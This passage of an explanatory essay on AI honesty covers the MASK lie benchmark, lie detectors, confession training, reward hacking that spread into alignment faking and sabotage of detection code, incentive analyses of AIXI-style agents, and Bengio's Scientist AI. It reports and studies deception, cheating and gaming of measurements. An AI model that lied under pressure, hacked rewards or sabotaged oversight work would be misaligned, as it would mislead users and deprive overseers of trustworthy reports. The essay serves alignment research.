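Wen and colleagues compared answers with the facts, so their main results concern truth and persuasion rather than honesty. A model that writes a faulty program may believe that it works. They also tried a lie detector that uses a network's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the models trained for approval, it did little better than guessing.

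Wen and colleagues conclude that methods for catching deliberately planted deception may fail on deception that arises by accident. The detector would also have failed if the models didn't know their answers were wrong, because then they wouldn't have been lying.

El and Zou come closer to measuring honesty, because each model had the correct description when it wrote the pitch. A model could still have misread the description or filled a gap with a guess.

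Liang and colleagues tried to measure belief directly. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about the statement and took the probability it gave to the answer "true" as its belief $p$. They then compared this with its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 if it said the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

$$1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth.

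Suppose an assistant believes that two of four pumps each have a 90% chance of being faulty and that the other two each have a 10% chance. If it calls the first two faulty and the others sound, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it reverses all four claims, the correlation is $-1$ and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on what it believes. If it calls one pump in each pair faulty, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

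Training for customer satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. AIXI behaves like this in the faulty-pump example. (The index couldn't score AIXI there, since a report that never varies has no correlation with anything.)

The measure assumes that the multiple-choice answer reveals what the model believes. But that answer is another output of the same network, and training may have changed it too. Researchers have to infer a language model's belief from one kind of answer and use it to judge another, which they don't have to do with AIXI.

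### Statements under pressure

MASK, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, applies this comparison to any model that can answer questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone else believe it. The paper points out that many supposed honesty tests only measure how much a model knows.

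Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. The model also gets the question three times in neutral terms, separately from that prompt, and for yes-or-no facts it gets two related questions as well. If its neutral answers agree, they count as its belief. A second model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

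Suppose a model wrongly says that the rate was below 5%, both when asked neutrally and under pressure. It gets a low mark for accuracy but hasn't lied. If it instead gives the correct figure when asked neutrally and a false one in the press statement, it is accurate but has lied. Ren and colleagues checked 150 cases by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of them.

"The MASK Benchmark" reports tests of 30 models. Of the ten leading models whose lie rates it lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63.0%. None of the leading models it compares was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Responses that were neither lies nor honest statements were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief.

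Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models. Those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but less honest, with a correlation of $-0.60$. This result agrees with the earlier argument that better predictions don't by themselves make AIXI's reports more honest. The result doesn't show that greater ability causes dishonesty, because the models also differed in how their developers trained them.

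MASK provides little evidence about whether reward causes lying. The models receive no reward during the test, and Ren and colleagues didn't vary the rewards in training. The pressure to lie comes from the prompt, which in some cases directly asks for a false statement. A model might comply because training rewarded it for following instructions, or because it learned from misleading press statements that people wrote in similar situations.

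Liang and colleagues found that prompts can have a similar effect. They prompted existing models, without further training, to represent both a customer who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own commercial interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So a model can respond to a described conflict of interest even when it receives no reward.

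### Later MASK scores

Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard shows results on 500 private examples, which developers can't train on directly. The honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies. The highest score rose only from 96.13 in September 2025 to 96.28 in October 2026.

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 95.33 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 87.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 82.13 |
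| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.27 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.53 |

Reasoning before answering has no consistent effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about ten points higher when it reasoned first, but o3-mini scored 49.73 with little reasoning and 46.80 with a lot, a difference within the margin of error. Liang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step increased their empty rhetoric and paltering.

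*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its own models, lists results of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

A high score doesn't mean that a model usually tells people what it believes, because evasive answers count in its favour. A model that refused every question would score 100. Scale Labs puts the share of answers that are evasive or reflect no clear belief at roughly 25% to 35%. If that range applies to a model scoring 96, it answers honestly on only about 61% to 71% of examples. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers said that lies of omission also count as evasion, so a model that misleads people with selective truths could still score well.

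Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. xAI, which now publishes as SpaceXAI, reports dishonesty rates of 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5 in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. It uses its own grading, which doesn't count a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is reasonable, since an actor's lines aren't reports of what the actor believes. But a model writing a press statement for a company is also playing a role, and readers may believe the statement, so the score depends heavily on which kinds of role-playing the grader excludes.

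### Honesty with a reward of its own

Developers can train models directly for honesty rather than rely on other rewards to produce it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that such training reduced deception, as measured by MASK. Grok Code Fast 1, an earlier xAI model, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post, notes that the company's own limit was 50%. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant.

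If honesty training conflicts with a reward for pleasing the user, the model may learn whichever behavior earns more reward. OpenAI researchers tried to avoid this conflict in a December 2025 paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request as usual and then, when asked, write a "confession" describing how well its answer followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on how honest the confession is judged to be, and does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore admit it without losing the reward for the task.

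The researchers tested the model in situations unlike those in training, including ones that tempted it to make up facts, ignore instructions or cheat. It often confessed to faults that it had concealed in its first answer. On average across the tests, it misbehaved and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

The 4.4% figure is the share of all cases in which a model both misbehaved and stayed silent. The share of misbehaviour that goes unreported also depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would be concealing 22% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in only 5%, it would be concealing 88%.

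These results fit the prediction that a model will report more honestly when honesty doesn't reduce its task reward, but they are weak evidence that separating honesty from task reward was the cause. Training improved the confessions only modestly, so much of the honesty was there before training. A stronger test would train a second model the same way, except that admitting a fault would lower its task reward. If that model confessed much less often, the separation would probably be the reason.

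The method still relies on a judge. The researchers assume that admitting a fault is usually an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a convincing cover story. Their results give this some support, especially for flagrant misbehaviour. But if the judge made predictable mistakes, training would reward confessions that matched those mistakes.

Separating the two rewards would matter less to AIXI, because it adds up all the rewards it expects to receive. It might choose its first answer partly for the reward it could later get by confessing. It would also misreport if it expected honesty to lead to less rewarding tasks later, as in the ballroom example.

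### Cheating that spreads

Rewards can affect honesty even in conversations unrelated to the rewarded task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, reports an example. "Reward hacking" means earning a reward without doing the task, for instance by making a faulty program appear to pass its tests.

Researchers gave a model information about reward hacking tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. In other tests, it also cooperated with people who had harmful aims and pretended to share its developers' goals while reasoning privately about different ones. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

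Ordinary safety training on chat-like questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools, so testing it only in chats would have missed the problem.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the reward the same but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour largely did not spread. Their explanation is that a model learns to associate cheating with being a badly behaved system in general only when it cheats against its developers' wishes.

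If AIXI expected the same rewards with and without permission to cheat, the permission wouldn't affect its honesty elsewhere. What the trained model learned about honesty depended on what the cheating meant in context, as well as on how much reward it brought. That is hard to explain if the model was simply maximising reward, and fits better with Anthropic's persona selection model.

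## Designs that separate reports from reward

An operator can only change how much reward the agent gets for honest reports. The agent's designer can also change what it maximises, display its beliefs directly instead of relying on its reports, or build a predictor that doesn't choose actions.

### Giving AIXI a different goal

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's total reward with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. The agent uses the same mixture of programs as AIXI and picks the policy with the highest expected $u$. The environment no longer has to send rewards, so there may be no reward signal for the agent to seize. To guarantee that a best policy exists, Wyeth and Hutter require that events in the distant future change $u$ by very little. Without this condition,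 an agent could keep postponing a benefit to make it larger and never receive it.

These designs don't address honesty, but a designer could write a scoring rule into the utility function $u$. Suppose the agent displays its probability that a pump is faulty, and scores 1 minus the Brier loss (the squared error) once its camera shows the inside of the pump. If it is 90% sure of a fault and can't influence the pump or the camera, it does best to display 0.9, for an expected score of 0.91. If it can influence them, it could score 1 by displaying 1 and then breaking the pump or holding a photograph of a broken pump in front of the lens.

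This utility function can't reward a correct answer about something the agent never observes. If nobody opens the pump, the history may be the same whether the pump is faulty or sound, and then $u$ is the same too. The designer still has to decide how much an unchecked report is worth, which creates a new incentive. An agent that expects 0.91 from an inspection has a reason to keep the pump shut if an unchecked report is worth 0.95, and a reason to get it opened if the report is worth 0.5.

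### Paying the agent to match its own beliefs

A different utility function avoids some of these problems by comparing the report with the agent's belief instead of the outcome. The mixture's probabilities depend only on the history, so $u$ can include them. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent displays in cycle $t$, and let $b_t$ be the probability that its mixture gives to the same event. Define

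$$u = 1 - \sum_t \gamma_t\,(p_t - b_t)^2$$

where the weights $\gamma_t$ are positive and add up to 1. This meets Wyeth and Hutter's condition, because distant cycles have very little weight. An operator couldn't pay for honesty in this way, since he can't see $b_t$, but the agent's own definition can refer to it. The agent therefore has an intrinsic incentive to be honest.

It would also give honest answers in two cases where the Brier score fails. In the petrol example, the agent's belief after displaying $p$ is $0.3 + 0.5p$, so displaying the honest 0.6 has no loss, while displaying 1 has a loss of 0.04. In the ballroom example, the agent gains nothing by making tomorrow's question easier, because an honest 0.7 already has no loss.

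This agent would be honest but not very useful. It has no reason to examine the pump, because an honest 0.5 scores as well as an honest 0.99. A designer who wants it to do a job has to add a second goal, which may conflict with honesty. Suppose the agent also values the operator's payments, and its utility in each cycle is the payment minus $w$ times the squared misreport. If the operator pays 0.8 more for a displayed 0 than for an honest 0.9, the false report gains the agent 0.8 and loses it $0.81w$, so the agent misreports whenever $w$ is below about 0.99.

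The formula also leaves $b_t$ undefined for questions like the one about the flooded cellar, and it is hard to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an algorithm can approximate an agent's expected utility from below if, among other conditions, it can approximate $u$ from below. A utility function that contains $b_t$ generally doesn't meet that condition.

### Wanting to know

Wyeth and Hutter's framework also covers Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they value surprise. One version measures surprise in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent gave its observation. An observation with a probability of one quarter is worth 2 bits. Each program in AIXI's mixture makes a definite prediction, so this observation also eliminates programs that held three quarters of the surviving weight.

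Such an agent learns from what people do after a report, not from the report itself. Suppose it is 90% sure that the pump is faulty. If it displays "faulty", the operator will open the pump in front of the camera, which gives an expected surprise of

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

If the agent displays "sound", it considers him equally likely to accept this or start an argument. His reaction would then give the agent 1 bit of information, so it displays "sound".

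The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more confident about the pump, because it can learn less by telling the operator the truth. If it were 99% sure of the fault, it would expect to gain only 0.08 bits from the inspection. Its incentive is still instrumental, since it would be honest if honesty led to an informative experiment.

### Reading the belief directly

A designer could also stop AIXI from choosing the report and connect the screen to its mixture. In the notation of the decision rule, the screen would show

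$$P(e \mid h,a) = \frac{W(hae)}{W(h)}$$

added up over every perception $e$ in which the camera sees rain. This is AIXI's degree of belief in rain. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the operator pays for the answer, so the display is honest by construction.

The displayed numbers may not add up to 1, because some of AIXI's programs stop producing output. The screen might show 0.6 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather, with 0.1 missing. One interpretation is that the missing 0.1 is the probability AIXI assigns to its interaction with the world ending, which researchers have described as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating the missing probability with death, and think it equally natural to treat it as ignorance. The probability of rain could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7.

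AIXI can still influence the display through its other actions. Suppose it believes the pump has a 50% chance of being faulty, and the operator gives it a reward of 1 whenever the displayed probability of a fault is below 0.6. AIXI can switch on a vibration sensor that would show whether the pump is faulty. If it does, the display will go to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5. If it leaves the sensor off, the display stays at 0.5 and its reward is 1. The display always matches AIXI's belief, but AIXI leaves the sensor off to avoid learning something that would reduce its reward.

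Reading a trained network's beliefs is much harder, because its parameters don't include a labelled list of hypotheses. Friedl and colleagues note that developers may be unable to observe a system's beliefs, in which case they can't base rewards on them. Developers can train a detector on the network's internal activity, but they need examples for which they already know the right answer. The detector might fit those examples just as well by tracking what people would conclude instead of what the network believes. A detector that works on known examples may also fail to generalize to other models, as Wen and colleagues' lie detector did.

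A language model does provide one set of probabilities directly, those for the next word. But these are predictions about text. Suppose an inspector writes "sound" about 95% of sound pumps and 70% of faulty ones. A model that is 90% sure of a fault should expect him to write "sound" with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.725$$

Someone who took this number for the model's belief about the pump would think it was probably sound.

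### A predictor without a goal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI, a predictor that answers the question about the pump instead of the one about the inspector. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares Scientist AI to the laws of physics, which have no preference about how the world turns out.

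Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design formally. The system estimates how probable a statement $y$ is, given a context $x$ and a fixed set of training data $D$. Its target is

$$P_0(y \mid x, D)$$

where $P_0$ is a prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short descriptions. This resembles AIXI's mixture of programs without the step that chooses an action.

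The training data would distinguish claims from verified facts. Developers would record most text as something a particular source wrote, with a date and place, and reserve a separate factual form for direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s², but would not state the claim itself as fact. A user could then ask whether the inspector will write "sound" and get a probability of 0.725, or use the factual form to ask whether the pump is sound and get 0.1.

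On many subjects, developers would have almost no verified facts to include. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most evidence about psychology, history or what people want consists of claims, which often contradict each other. So when the system explains why somebody made a claim, it must consider whether the claim is true. A second network, the Explainer, suggests other possible causes of the claim, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. If many people claim that the Earth is flat, the system may find that a shared false belief explains this better than a flat Earth.

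### Accurate forecasts that steer the world

A predictor can be accurate and still push events towards a particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes any chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. It could therefore steer the number to 10 using only accurate forecasts, by giving a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

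Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that favours a predictor for the effects of its answers. For instance, developers couldn't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best. They could use later events as data for a new training run, but not to reward the current predictor for its effects.

They call the mathematical form of this rule consequence invariance. A consequence-invariant predictor must give mirrored answers when possible futures are exchanged in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping up and down in the example. If it gives a 75% chance of a rise when the number is 5, it must give a 25% chance of a rise when the number is −5. A predictor that steers towards 10 fails because it gives a 75% chance in both places. One that steers towards 0 passes because the swap leaves 0 where it is.

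Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact target probabilities have this property. A partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors, so they don't require every such predictor to have it. They do require training to treat mirrored predictors alike, which they admit would be hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

The predictor must still account for the effect of publishing an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle predicted what would happen if nobody read its answer, whereas Scientist AI predicts what would happen if people saw a particular answer. Separate code then looks for an answer that would remain accurate once published, such as 0.6 in the petrol example. If there are several, as in the bank run, the code can choose the safest by criteria that people checked in advance.

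### How unlikely a dangerous predictor is

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To guard against this, the system estimates whether releasing an answer would make a specified harm more likely than saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use would raise the odds of the harm above a chosen limit even with this guardrail. Their main theorem is

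$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

The predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by how far their answers are from the target. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

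The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that $C$ exists, so the result is useful only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of predictors would make all 10,000 errors.

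They give this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network uses the same parameters for all of these judgements, so one flaw, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause thousands of errors. If one predictor in 1,000 had a flaw that was enough to cause the harm, $R$ would be at least 0.001. Nobody can estimate $R$ for accurate predictors just by sampling random networks, because they almost never predict well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests could show $R$ is too large but could not by themselves show it is small.

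They argue that $C$ is small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. This is a good reason to expect less deception than from training on approval, which directly rewards pleasing falsehoods. The argument doesn't give a value for $C$, because training could still favour a dangerous predictor for some unrelated reason.

The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't need $C$ or $R$. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches its target, so the system is safe in the limit if the target would be safe behind the same guardrail. The theorems don't cover deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data.

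The 2026 paper's argument for Scientist AI is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what marking the data must achieve but give no complete algorithm for doing it, and they leave empirical tests to future work. Bengio is more confident about the engineering, and told 80,000 Hours that the design could reuse current networks and training methods and would not take a decade.

### Withholding and lying

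Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. A predictor without goals can still learn the wrong meaning for the factual form. If developers use that form only for statements that engineers have correctly verified, the predictor could learn that it marks either what is true or what engineers would conclude, which is the ambiguity behind the impossibility theorem.

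Bengio's 2025 talk, which came before that paper, deals with the same problem. He concedes that his design doesn't fully solve it, because the system may know something and still answer that it doesn't know. But he argues that with enough data and computing power, the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, so people could trust its confident answers. He considers this sufficient for safety, since operators could refuse any action that the system doesn't confidently rate as low-risk.

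Future harm is rarely certain either way, so he would ask the system about its probability instead. The statement that the probability of harm, given the data, lies between 0.90 and 0.95 is either true or false, and the system could in principle work out which.

But if the predictor learned what engineers would conclude, it could confidently say that a subtly faulty pump is in good condition, rather than withhold an answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that training will favour the true meaning because it explains more of the data, and more simply. One hidden fault could explain the vibration readings, the noise and the complaints of several operators, while the engineers' opinion that the pump is in good condition explains none of them.

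This argument is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which assumes that training doesn't favor any agent over another that performs equally well. Scientist AI's training is supposed to favor explanations that account for more of the data. But the design works only if favoring those explanations reliably selects the true meaning, which Bengio and colleagues present as an assumption to test rather than a proven result.

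Bengio also said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of a statement might drift during training, and suggested testing whether the system still interprets statements as an ordinary language model would. The system's explanations of its answers might help people notice this drift. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, which would not appear in any explanation.

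The interviewer from 80,000 Hours raised another criticism, that people could easily turn an honest predictor into an agent. A short program could query the predictor for how likely the operator is to approve of each possible report, then display the one most likely to be approved. The result would be an evaluation simulator, much as AIXI is an honest predictor attached to a rule for choosing actions.

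Bengio's longer-term plan is to build agents from the predictor while keeping its safety guarantees. He warns that a clever agent could search for actions that a guardrail misjudges, so he wants the predictor to estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. Such an agent could also use the predictor to check whether each report is true before displaying it. Its reports would then be honest even when a lie would earn more approval, provided that the predictor had learned the right meaning of "true" and the agent could not skip the check.
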